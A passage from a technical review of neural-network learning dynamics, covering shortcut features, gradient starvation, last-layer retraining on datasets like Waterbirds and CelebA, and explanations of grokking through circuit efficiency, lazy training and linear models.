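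*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that features common in the data slow the learning of rarer ones, and named this effect gradient starvation. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues proved that strengthening the stronger of two linked features reduces a network's final response to the weaker one. Their proof covers two-class problems and networks so wide that the output is nearly linear in the weights. The result applies to the end of training, so training such a network for longer would not solve the problem.

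They also trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on points arranged in two interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the crescents slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only horizontal position, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a switch to Adam did not restore the curved boundary.

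Pezeshki and colleagues did restore it by replacing weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output, which kept the network from continuing to lower its loss by strengthening the shortcut. They tested a variant on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in which the network had to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

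### Shortcuts that beat better features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found cases of starvation so severe that networks learned essentially nothing of the useful features other than the shortcut. Each input had 50 features, and any one of them was enough to determine the class. On the first, a single threshold separated the two classes. On each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, which takes four thresholds to separate.

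After training, the researchers replaced one set of features at a time with values drawn at random from the dataset. They measured how well the networks' outputs ranked one class above the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.5 when they randomised the simple feature, but stayed at 1.0 when they randomised all 49 banded features, which barely changed the outputs. The networks could learn the bands, since they reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples when the simple feature was missing.

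The same thing happened with images that showed either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. Ensembles of separately trained networks also ignored the complex features, because every member had learned the same simple one.

Networks can rely on a shortcut even when it is less accurate than the alternative. In another version of the experiment, the simple feature gave no information in a tenth of the examples, which limited a rule based on it to 95% accuracy. The networks still relied on it exclusively and got about 95% of new examples right, although any one of the banded features would have allowed 100%.

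To explain such preferences, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, 2023) separated two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature alone indicates the right class, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated inputs of 100 numbers from two hidden features, a core feature and a shortcut, and multiplied each feature by a chosen strength. The core feature was right 90% of the time. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time but 64 times as strong, networks relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it even more.

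Linear networks were much less biased. That makes sense when the classes overlap, because a linear classifier then has a single best setting, and making a feature stronger just makes its best weight smaller. For two-layer ReLU networks, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule that predicts which feature the network favours, but not by how much. The network responds more to the feature with the larger product *a*μ, where *a* is the feature's strength and μ is the distance from the class average to the boundary, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and 85% to μ = 1.04, so the network should favour the less predictive feature once it is more than about 1.24 times as strong as the other.

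Availability also affected image classifiers. One relied on a large shape over a smaller one whose colour was a more reliable guide to the class. In a bird-identification task, removing the background's colour or enlarging the bird increased accuracy on pictures where the bird and background indicated different classes. Outside designed datasets, a shortcut's availability may be hard to separate from its correlation with the answer, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that measured availability rises with that correlation.

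### Underweighted features and missing ones

A classifier may have learned to detect a useful feature that hardly affects its answers. Its last layer takes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers compute, and the weight on the useful feature can be too small. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by keeping the earlier layers fixed and training a new last layer on a small set of examples in which the shortcut did not predict the answer.

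Their main example was Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. In the training set, 240 of the 4,795 pictures were mismatched, with a land bird on water or a water bird on land. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background from 74.9% to 92.9%, but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. Making the background grey had a similar effect without any retraining. A network trained without any mismatched pictures scored 38.4% on its worst combination but 94% when the background was grey.

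Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's output for a picture was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. This fits the idea of two sub-models that contribute unequally to one answer. Because the network adds the outputs before converting them to probabilities, a very strong response to the background can outweigh a correct but weaker response to the bird.

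These networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they may have been able to recognise birds before they were trained on the shortcut. The researchers therefore trained other networks from scratch on pairs of pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit matched the answer in 95% or 99% of training examples, a new last layer could recover the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the digit always matched the answer, a new last layer could still distinguish two other digits, or coats from dresses, using networks that had scored 0% on mismatched pairs, but it did much worse with cars and trucks.

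A network may have learned an abstract feature but given it too little weight, or it may never have learned the feature at all. Gwern's account, in which a better sub-model gains weight within the ensemble, fits the first case, where a few well-chosen examples may be enough to correct the weights. If the feature is missing, reweighting can't help, and the earlier layers have to be trained on different data or with a different method.

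Retraining the last layer isn't a perfect way to tell the two cases apart. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour and shape even from untrained networks, so decoding a feature does not prove that the network learned it. *Learned Feature Representations Are Biased by Complexity, Learning Order, Position, and More* reports that how strongly a network represents a feature may not match the feature's role in the network's computation. Retraining the last layer also doesn't always remove a network's reliance on shortcuts. ImageNet classifiers tend to go by texture when texture and shape conflict. Retraining only the last layer on pictures without normal textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21% to 34%, while training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81%. On medical images, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient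 for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that the method could help the worst-served group but left the classifier susceptible to shortcuts.

Kirichenko and colleagues ran the same test on BERT, a language model from 2018. The task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "no" and "never" were a misleading clue. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the worst group from 65.9% to 74.7%, a smaller gain than on the birds. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) studied reliance on cues such as formatting patterns in small instruction-tuned language models. BERT is far smaller than current language models, and these results don't establish how often larger models have an abstract feature that they underuse.

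### When a shortcut should give way

A network should rely less on a shortcut if the data contain enough counterexamples, if another feature can remove loss that the shortcut leaves, or if training penalizes the shortcut more than the alternative.

The logistic loss gives a rough measure of how much counterexamples help. Suppose a shortcut is wrong in a share *q* of the examples and the network has learned nothing else. The loss is lowest when the network's confidence matches the shortcut's accuracy, at a margin of ln((1 − *q*)/*q*). The factor 1 − *p* is then *q* on the examples the shortcut gets right and 1 − *q* on the counterexamples. An abstract feature that is always right receives the average of this factor over all examples:

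(1 − *q*)*q* + *q*(1 − *q*) = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

Half of that signal comes from the counterexamples, however rare they are. The table compares the signal with the 0.5 that the feature would receive at the start of training.

| Share of counterexamples | Shortcut's margin | Signal for the abstract feature | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.18 | 3 times |
| 5% | 2.9 | 0.095 | 5 times |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.020 | 25 times |
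| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.002 | 250 times |
| None | Keeps growing | Falls towards 0 | Keeps growing |

Even a few counterexamples therefore mean that the shortcut delays its replacement rather than blocking it. This agrees with the difference Kirichenko and colleagues found on the cars and trucks between a shortcut that matches the label 99% of the time and one that always matches it.

The calculation fails if the network memorises the counterexamples, because the errors on them then disappear as well. This probably happened in the experiment with the 95% accurate feature. The networks fitted 98.4% to 99.9% of the training examples, more than the simple feature alone could explain, yet they did not use the banded features. Many varied counterexamples should work better than a few that the network sees repeatedly.

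LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a shortcut can delay learning of the true rule even when every example is new. Their inputs were strings of *d* bits, and the answer depended on whether the first two bits differed. A third bit matched the answer in all but a small share of cases. If that share shrinks faster than 1/log *d* as *d* grows, a two-layer network learns the third bit first. The network gets nearly all cases right when the third bit matches the answer and nearly all wrong when it doesn't, even after about as many examples as it would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut. The theorem does not rule out the network learning the true rule later.

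When the share of counterexamples stayed fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule. It also keeps the shortcut, and its neurons divide into one sub-network for each. One possible reason the shortcut survives is the logistic loss. If the margins from the shortcut and the abstract feature simply add, and the abstract feature's margin becomes large, the shortcut's margin settles at half its earlier value, or about 1.5 with 5% counterexamples. By then the abstract feature decides every answer, so the loss creates little pressure to remove the rest of the shortcut.

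A network can learn a second feature to reduce the loss that a shortcut leaves, yet still rely mainly on the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits whose colour matched the label 85% of the time on average. The digit's shape matched it only 75% of the time, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. When colour and shape disagree, the most accurate rule on the training data therefore follows colour. A normally trained network scored 23.7% on a test in which colour usually indicated the wrong label. A network trained with a penalty on its outputs scored 68.4%, but its training accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 91.1% without the penalty, and the researchers had used the test data to choose the penalty's strength.

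In that experiment, nothing in the training data favoured shape over colour. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, where relying on a spurious feature can reduce error on new data from the training distribution. More data from the same distribution would not correct this reliance.

### Weight decay and the cost of a shortcut

Weight decay might remove a shortcut that the loss tolerates, provided the shortcut needs larger weights than the abstract solution. Work on grokking makes a similar comparison between memorising and general solutions under the name of circuit efficiency. Khanh, Hoa and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derived a formula for how long weight decay takes to replace memorised answers. In a preprint from March 2026, the same research group extended the formula to shortcuts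 and called the process a norm-hierarchy transition. Apart from a constant factor, the claimed delay is

*T* ≈ (1/ηλ) ln(*V*ₛ/*V*ₐ)

where η is the step size, λ the strength of weight decay, and *V*ₛ and *V*ₐ the squared parameter norms of the shortcut and abstract solutions.

Once the shortcut fits every training example, the loss gradient is close to zero and weight decay alone shrinks the weights. The squared norm then falls roughly as e^(−2ηλ*t*), where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and *t* is the number of steps, so the time it takes to fall by a given factor is proportional to the logarithm of that factor. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a tenfold fall takes about 11,500 steps and a hundredfold fall takes twice as long. Doubling the weight decay would halve both times.

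The theory assumes that both solutions fit the training data, that the network finds the shortcut first, and that the shortcut has the larger norm. The last assumption is doubtful for many shortcuts, which often take little computation. The preprint's speculation about language models gives the shortcut the smaller norm, which would make the predicted delay negative. The formula gives the time needed for the norm to fall, but the derivation doesn't explain why the abstract solution would then take over. As the weights shrink, the shortcut's outputs weaken and the loss rises again, so the gradient could rebuild the shortcut.

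The group's main test on images used CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured borders, and the researchers varied how often the border's colour matched the class in training. After 200 passes through the data, accuracy on pictures without borders was 78.2% when the colour had matched half the time, 74.8% at 80%, 58.5% at 95% and 10.2%, or about chance, when it had always matched. These results suggest that counterexamples, meaning training pictures whose border colour doesn't match the class, are important whether or not the norm theory is right.

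The evidence about the norm is weaker. At a 95% match, moderate weight decay gave the best accuracy, and the norm rose and then fell, as the theory predicts. But with weak weight decay, one network reached 73.9% accuracy while its norm fell by only 4%, compared with 78.1% and a 66% fall at its best setting. Another network's norm fell by 67%, but its accuracy was only 50.5%. The formula also requires the delay to vary inversely with weight decay, and it did not.

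Two other datasets showed no sign of a switch. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group stayed between 7% and 9% at every strength of weight decay. On CelebA, with smiling as the answer and blond hair as the shortcut, worst-group accuracy was slightly lower with the strongest weight decay (87.0%) than with the weakest (89.1%). The preprint attributes both results to the lack of a clear difference in norm between the two solutions. That explanation would be more convincing if the researchers could measure the difference before training, which they leave to future work.

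The closest thing to an independent test is *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026), although Howe credits Khanh with comments on earlier work. It studies grokking rather than shortcuts. Howe held the parameter norm at fixed values, with three runs for each, while small networks learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Above the best value, each extra 10 units of norm made ordinary training take at least 31 times as long to generalise. With an added training term that encouraged similar internal representations for related inputs, the same increase multiplied the time by only 1.22.

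Later papers from the original group also leave the role of the norm unsettled. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that holding the norm high delays grokking without preventing it, but the delay carries over only partly to a parity task. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) identifies a change in the network's internal representations, not in its norm, as the signal immediately before generalisation. The shortcut theory is best treated as a conjecture from a single preprint, and its clearest support comes from arithmetic tasks.

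Weight decay can still affect shortcuts without following that formula. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) found that it was one of the most important settings for reducing reliance on spurious features in methods that also tell a network which parts of an image to ignore. Weight decay made no difference to the crescents, however. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) showed in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* that penalties meant to remove shortcuts can also suppress the features that determine the answer.

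## Memorising and generalising circuits in grokking

Once a network fits every training example, little error remains to drive the growth of another solution. In grokking, the network still replaces its memorising solution with one that generalises, sometimes hundreds of thousands of steps after reaching near-perfect training accuracy. Grokking is the strongest evidence that abstract solutions overtake memorising ones, mainly because researchers have worked out what some of these networks compute after the change.

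### A late jump in accuracy

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small Transformers in *Grokking* to complete mathematical tables such as division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn its properties only from the equations. When a network was trained on half of the division table, its accuracy on that half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the held-back half barely moved until step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to catch up. The loss on the held-back half rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell again.

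The delay depended strongly on the amount of training data. When networks trained on about 25% to 30% of a table of ways to reorder five objects, removing one percentage point of the table lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would multiply the time by between five and eight. When the networks trained on much more of the table, the two accuracies rose almost together. On a few other tables, the networks never generalised within the step limit. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, they failed even when they trained on 95% of the entries.

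### A circuit for modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer Transformer adds numbers modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it generalised after around 10,000 epochs.

The network treats addition as rotation. For a frequency *k*, it represents the number *a* as the angle 2π*ka*/113. Adding two angles adds the numbers, and because a full turn has no effect, the sum wraps around at 113. The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score:

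score(*c*) = Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

At the right answer every cosine equals 1. The main network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so if all five count equally, the right answer scores 5. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost matching the right answer, but only about 1.4 in total. The frequencies are a little like members of an ensemble, because different wrong answers come close to the right one at different frequencies. But they all carry out the same algorithm, so combining them is averaging within one abstract solution.

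Ablation confirmed this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues then applied the same two ablations throughout training. The training loss without the five frequencies measures how well the network can do by other means, mainly memorisation. The loss with only those frequencies measures how far the rotation circuit has developed.

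| Epochs | Phase | Training loss without the five frequencies | Loss with only the five frequencies | Loss on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Falls | High | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Rises | Starts to fall | Still high |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During the middle phase, the network came to depend on rotation for its training answers, but its accuracy on new sums jumped only later, as the memorised part of the output faded. The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and faster during cleanup, which suggested to Nanda and colleagues that weight decay drives both phases. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation, a training method that constrains how a network fits its data.

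Other networks solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that one-layer networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as the modulus, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113, and that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the frequencies arise from random weights in two-layer networks by what it calls a lottery ticket mechanism.

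### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposed that weight decay favours the general solution when both solutions fit the training data. A network with perfect accuracy still has some loss. With two possible answers, raising the logit margin from 5 to 10 cuts the loss from 0.0067 to 0.00005 without changing any answers. The gradient therefore continues to enlarge the outputs, while weight decay shrinks the weights that produce them. The balance between these two forces favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces a stronger output for a given parameter norm.

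On this account, grokking requires that the network can form both a memorising and a generalising circuit, and that the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. If it were not slower to learn, accuracy on new examples would rise along with training accuracy.

Varma and colleagues showed that these ingredients are sufficient in a very simple model. It contains two fixed lookup tables, G and M, and its scores are a weighted sum of theirs:

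*o*(*x*) = *w*_G *o*_G(*x*) + *w*_M *o*_M(*x*)

On a training input, both tables give the right answer a score of 1. On a new input, G gives 1 to the right answer and M gives 1 to a wrong one. The model therefore gets new inputs wrong while *w*_M is larger and right as soon as *w*_G exceeds it, so a gradual shift in the weights produces a sudden jump in accuracy on new inputs.

To make G slow to learn, the researchers wrote each weight as a product of two factors and trained the factors. The first factor starts at 0 for both M and G, while the second starts at 1 for M and 0.005 for G. As in the two-layer formula, each factor grows in proportion to the other, so *w*_G initially grows 40,000 times (1/0.005²) more slowly than *w*_M.

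Efficiency affects the loss through the penalty. A table with weight *w* has a parameter norm of *w*^(1/κ)*P*, with *P* = 1 for G and *P* = 2 for M. Here κ describes how quickly a circuit's output grows when all its weights grow together. For example, in a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases (constant terms added at each neuron), doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^κ.

Only the sum *w*_G + *w*_M affects the loss on the training data, so at the optimum the division between them is the one with the smallest penalty. If the squared norms of the two tables add up and κ is below 2, that division is

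*w*_G / *w*_M = (*P*_M / *P*_G)^(2κ/(2−κ))

With the researchers' value of κ = 1.2, the exponent is 3 and the ratio is 8 to 1, so some memorising remains at the end. When κ is 2 or more, all the weight ends up on the more efficient table.

In the simulation, *w*_G became noticeable only around step 2,500 and then largely replaced *w*_M, while the total norm fell. When the researchers raised G's norm to 4, making it less efficient than M, *w*_G never grew. When both tables learned at the same speed, there was no delay.

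The model helps explain why the gradient doesn't rebuild the old solution after weight decay has weakened it, which the norm theory of shortcuts left unexplained. The gradient can restore the lost output through either circuit, and the generalising circuit does so with a smaller increase in norm. However, the model assumes that both solutions are available from the start and differ only in how strongly they contribute, whereas a real network has to construct them.

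### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues also explained why the generalising circuit should be more efficient. Suppose researchers add one example to a training set that a network has already learned. If the network already predicts the new answer, the same weights still work. If it doesn't, it needs a larger weight norm to store the answer. A memorising circuit therefore becomes less efficient with nearly every added example, while a generalising circuit remains as efficient as before.

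At the critical dataset size, the memorising and generalising circuits are equally efficient. Suppose that, for outputs of a given strength, a memorising circuit needs 0.5 units of squared norm per example and a generalising circuit needs 800 units in total. Their squared norms are then equal at 1,600 examples. Doubling weight decay doubles both penalties, so the crossing point stays at 1,600. This is Gwern's comparison between a table of sums and the addition algorithm, with size measured by parameter norm.

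To check the argument, the researchers trained some networks on sums with random answers, which could only be memorised. They trained others on large sets of correct sums and kept those in which more than 95% of the output followed the rotation pattern. For a given output strength, the norm of the memorising networks rose with the number of examples, while that of the generalising networks did not. Results varied a lot between random starts, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones, so the critical size differs from run to run. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that larger networks can memorise more sums, so the critical size may also vary with the network's size.

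The theory predicts that a network will lose its general solution if its training set shrinks below the critical size, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks to answer all 12,769 sums correctly, then continued training them on smaller subsets. Training accuracy stayed perfect. Accuracy on the removed sums remained high when the subset was large enough, but fell to nearly zero below a fairly sharp threshold. Plots of this accuracy against subset size almost coincided for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts. Accuracy also fell on other arithmetic and reordering tasks, often to nearly 0%, and on most of them the threshold did not depend on weight decay.

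Ungrokking is probably the best evidence for the efficiency account. The general solution appears late in ordinary grokking, so it might take over only because training ran for long enough. But in ungrokking, a network that already has the general solution loses it during further training, which learning speed alone can't explain.

Close to the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. In theory, one circuit could then dominate, or both could survive and give middling accuracy on new sums. Varma and colleagues looked for the second outcome, which they call semi-grokking, in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training sums. At least 6 clearly showed it at the end. One network they describe settled at 83% accuracy.

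Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised fully. In one with 1,532 sums, accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for 10 million more. Then the parameter norm dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had found a more efficient generalising circuit, and that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalised fully with more training. If so, semi-grokking may be a slow stage of grokking rather than a stable mixture. The simple model also supports this view if κ is the number of layers, because it then predicts that only one circuit will remain in any network with two or more layers.

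The critical size is also not an exact threshold. Networks trained from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 sums, whereas ungrokking left networks at about 70% with 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone set the critical size, the two figures should match. Varma and colleagues accept that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and how training proceeds affect which circuits a network finds.

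### A few neurons take over

The circuits for modular addition are patterns of frequencies, and one layer of neurons can hold both the memorising and the generalising pattern. *A Tale of Two Circuits* found a clearer physical division between the two. Its networks had 1,000 hidden neurons and also grokked, learning the parity of three bits hidden among 40 from 1,000 example strings.

To find which neurons determined the network's predictions, the researchers removed as many neurons as they could without changing those predictions, starting with the ones that had the smallest incoming weights. This left a large group of neurons before the jump, but only the six or eight mentioned earlier after it. The smallest circuit that can compute three-bit parity has four neurons, but none of the five runs produced it.

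Until shortly before the jump, the small group of neurons that eventually dominated the network had an average norm close to that of the other neurons and of a random group of the same size. Its average norm then grew rapidly, while the norms of most other neurons shrank towards zero. At about the same time, the small group became able to reproduce the whole network's predictions by itself, and the remaining neurons became worse at doing so.

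The pruning method keeps the largest neurons, so the final group was bound to be large. The timing is more informative, because the method does not require the growth to coincide with the jump in accuracy. The researchers believe the growth caused the takeover, but they did not test this by preventing the growth. They also used a very small task, and a later search for competing sub-networks in the language model BERT found none.

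The solution before the jump can involve more than pure memory. In the same study, networks trained on addition reused the answer to 3 + 5 for 5 + 3. Their accuracy on new sums at that stage matched the share of those sums whose reversed version was in the training set, which is about half when the training set holds half of the table. Varma and colleagues also distinguish a memorising algorithm that treats *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* alike from one that does not, though they group the two together.

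### Grokking without weight decay

The longest delay that Power and colleagues reported, on division modulo 97, came from a network trained without weight decay. Varma and colleagues call the reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, but argue that the explanation is incomplete, not wrong. They suggest that gradient descent may have a built-in preference for efficient circuits, and that the speed of the switch may depend on this preference plus any weight decay. This would explain why grokking usually takes longer with weaker weight decay but can still happen with none. The suggestion is plausible, but they did not measure this preference, so their experiments don't test it.

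Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, gave a counterexample that is harder to reconcile with the efficiency account. They trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with squared-error loss, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it grokked while its parameter norm rose. Squared error gives each output a fixed target, so a network that has already reached its targets and then needs a larger norm to hold them has become less efficient, whereas the efficiency account requires it to become more efficient. That account concerns cross-entropy loss with weight decay, so the example limits its scope without showing that it fails under those conditions.

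Kumar and colleagues attribute grokking to a change from lazy training to feature learning (also called rich training). In lazy training, small changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, and the network behaves as if it were linear in its weights:

*f*(**w**) ≈ *f*(**w**₀) + ∇*f*(**w**₀)·(**w** − **w**₀)

Here **w**₀ is the vector of random starting weights. In lazy training, the network can recombine the features these weights provide, but it hardly changes those features. In feature learning, the weights move far enough to create new features. Multiplying the network's output by a large number α makes training lazier, because each weight needs to move only about 1/α as far to produce the same change in output.

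In their main example, the target depends on the square of the input along one hidden direction in *D* dimensions. To learn it, a lazy network needs a number of examples proportional to *D*², while a network that finds the direction needs a number proportional to *D*. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples against 100 when *D* = 100. With a number of examples between these two, a network that starts out lazy can fit its training set long before it generalises. At first the network fitted the examples with linear features, although the target has no linear part, and its error on new inputs rose. After one or two thousand epochs, its weights turned towards the hidden direction and the error fell.

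Changing α lengthened the delay or removed it. In the one-layer Transformer from Nanda and colleagues' experiment, a small enough α also made grokking practically disappear. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had already produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and explained it by the size of the weights. To produce it on handwritten digits, they enlarged the starting weights. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay on the digits by lowering α without changing those large weights. In their view, large starting weights matter because they make training lazy.

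The two explanations are partly compatible. Varma and colleagues say they don't know why generalising circuits develop slowly, and lazy training is a possible reason. But a change from lazy training to feature learning does not by itself explain ungrokking, in which a network that already has the right features loses them when its training set shrinks. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines elements of both explanations. In its analysis, training quickly reaches the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the feature-learning one, and weight decay can start or speed up the drift. The causal role of the norm is still unclear, however, according to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025).

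The main difference for the ensemble hypothesis is what happens to the first solution. Varma and colleagues describe two circuits that coexist and change in strength. In Kumar and colleagues' polynomial example, a single set of weights changes direction, and the early fit is not a separate part of the network that another part later replaces.

### Delayed accuracy in linear models

A delayed jump can also occur in models too simple to contain rival circuits. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained a linear model to copy the outputs of another linear model and derived its behaviour exactly.

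The student's error splits into *d* independent directions. If the training inputs have variance νᵢ along direction *i*, the two losses at step *t* are approximately

training loss ≈ (1/*d*) Σ νᵢ e^(−4ηνᵢ*t*)  and  test loss ≈ (1/*d*) Σ e^(−4ηνᵢ*t*)

where η is the step size. The student learns slowly along directions in which the training inputs vary little. Errors in those directions barely affect the training loss, because νᵢ is small, but they count fully on new inputs. The test loss therefore falls later.

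To turn this into an accuracy, Levi and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if its squared error was below a fixed threshold. Training accuracy passes a given level first and test accuracy follows. Their approximate formula for the delay is

Δ*t* ≈ ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²)

where λ is the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. With η = 0.01, the delay is about 40 steps for λ = 0.1 and about 56,000 for λ = 0.9. In the second case, the test loss late in training is about 380 times the training loss, but both fall smoothly at the same rate. Nothing changes in the model when its accuracy jumps, so the jump comes only from the choice of threshold.

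This can't fully explain the results on modular arithmetic, where test loss rises before it falls and ablation separates the rotation circuit from the rest of the output. Kumar and colleagues' polynomial network also produced a rise and fall in test loss, so that pattern doesn't prove that circuits are competing. Evidence for competition has to come from examining the network's internals or from an intervention such as shrinking the training set.

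Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found delayed generalisation in linear regression, in Bayesian neural networks and in Gaussian processes, which predict by comparing new inputs with stored examples. They also induced it on arithmetic datasets by adding input dimensions of spurious information. They suggest that grokking may be possible in any model whose search is guided by both error and complexity. A weighted mixture would fit that description, but the description doesn't require one. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) analyses another solvable model that groks without switching from memorising to forming a circuit.

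### Trimming a general circuit

Cleanup does not always remove a rival solution. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) studied a network that computes shortest paths through a graph, a set of points joined by links of given lengths. To update a point's distance from the source, the standard Bellman–Ford algorithm adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the link from that neighbour, then takes the smallest sum. The researchers trained a two-layer network on a few graphs with at most six points and tested it on graphs with up to 200. They used L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and drives many of them to zero.

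The final circuit used 10 of the network's 18,240 connections. On its own, the circuit had a test loss of 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578. Without it, the network's loss was above 21,000.

The full network did well on the large graphs after about 1,000 epochs, almost as soon as its training loss had settled, so this was not a case of grokking. But the ten final connections did not work alone until about epoch 3,000. At epoch 1,000, the researchers found a larger circuit that already generalised and needed its additional connections, which later training gradually removed. In another set-up, the smallest circuit appeared only around epoch 18,000.

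The early circuit was therefore a bulkier form of the abstract solution, and later training refined it. This affects how to interpret the other experiments, because when a sub-network shrinks or the norm falls late in training, it can look as if a memorising solution has been replaced even when there never was one. To distinguish refinement from replacement, researchers need to test whether the parts that disappear would have generalised.

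When He, Jenne and colleagues also trained a network to predict which points were reachable from the source, it compared its estimate of the shortest distance with a threshold rather than developing a separate search procedure. This gave 100% accuracy even on the large test graphs, so only examining the circuit revealed the method.

### Behaviour and circuits can come apart

A network can also show the accuracy curve of grokking without forming the expected circuit. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, trained Transformers on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combine two facts, such as the birth year of someone's wife. To answer by reasoning, a network has to retrieve the wife and then her birth year. The networks saw all the facts individually in training, but the researchers left 5% of them out of the two-step training questions and used those facts in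 the two-step test questions.

They looked for the intermediate answer by translating the middle layers' activity into words. In an ordinary grokking run, the network fitted its training data by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to retrieve the right intermediate answer for the test questions. Accuracy on the final answers stabilised only after a million steps so, as in modular addition, part of the mechanism was in place well before accuracy reflected it.

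The researchers then added training questions that used each reserved fact as both the first and the second step. Within 300,000 training steps, every correct answer to the test questions involved the right intermediate answer. The network used the same reasoning path as the network that had grokked, without the long delay. They conclude that the path forms early for facts the network was trained to combine, and that the slow part of grokking brings the remaining facts into it. On this interpretation, an abstract solution exists early for most of the data and gradually extends to the rest, rather than appearing late and overtaking a memorising one.

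With added practice on only the second step, the networks' accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but they did not reach the correct answers through an intermediate answer that could be read out. They might still have represented the intermediate answer in another form. But further training on 2,000 new facts gave a second sign of a difference, because these networks memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones.

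Networks with the expected circuit did better, but only when the new fact was needed for the first step of a question, where they could use it immediately. When it was needed for the second step, they retrieved the right intermediate answer but got the final answer wrong, so the circuit had not become a general rule for combining any two facts. All of these networks applied the same layers repeatedly. The results may not carry over to standard Transformers, whose layers have separate weights and which have more difficulty with this kind of question.

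## Rival solutions that share parts

When small networks grokked three-bit parity, a few neurons took over and could soon reproduce the whole network's predictions by themselves. One solution can overtake another in this way only if the two can work separately. But in a fine-tuned language model and in a small Transformer that learns from its input, researchers found that the early and late solutions shared some parts.

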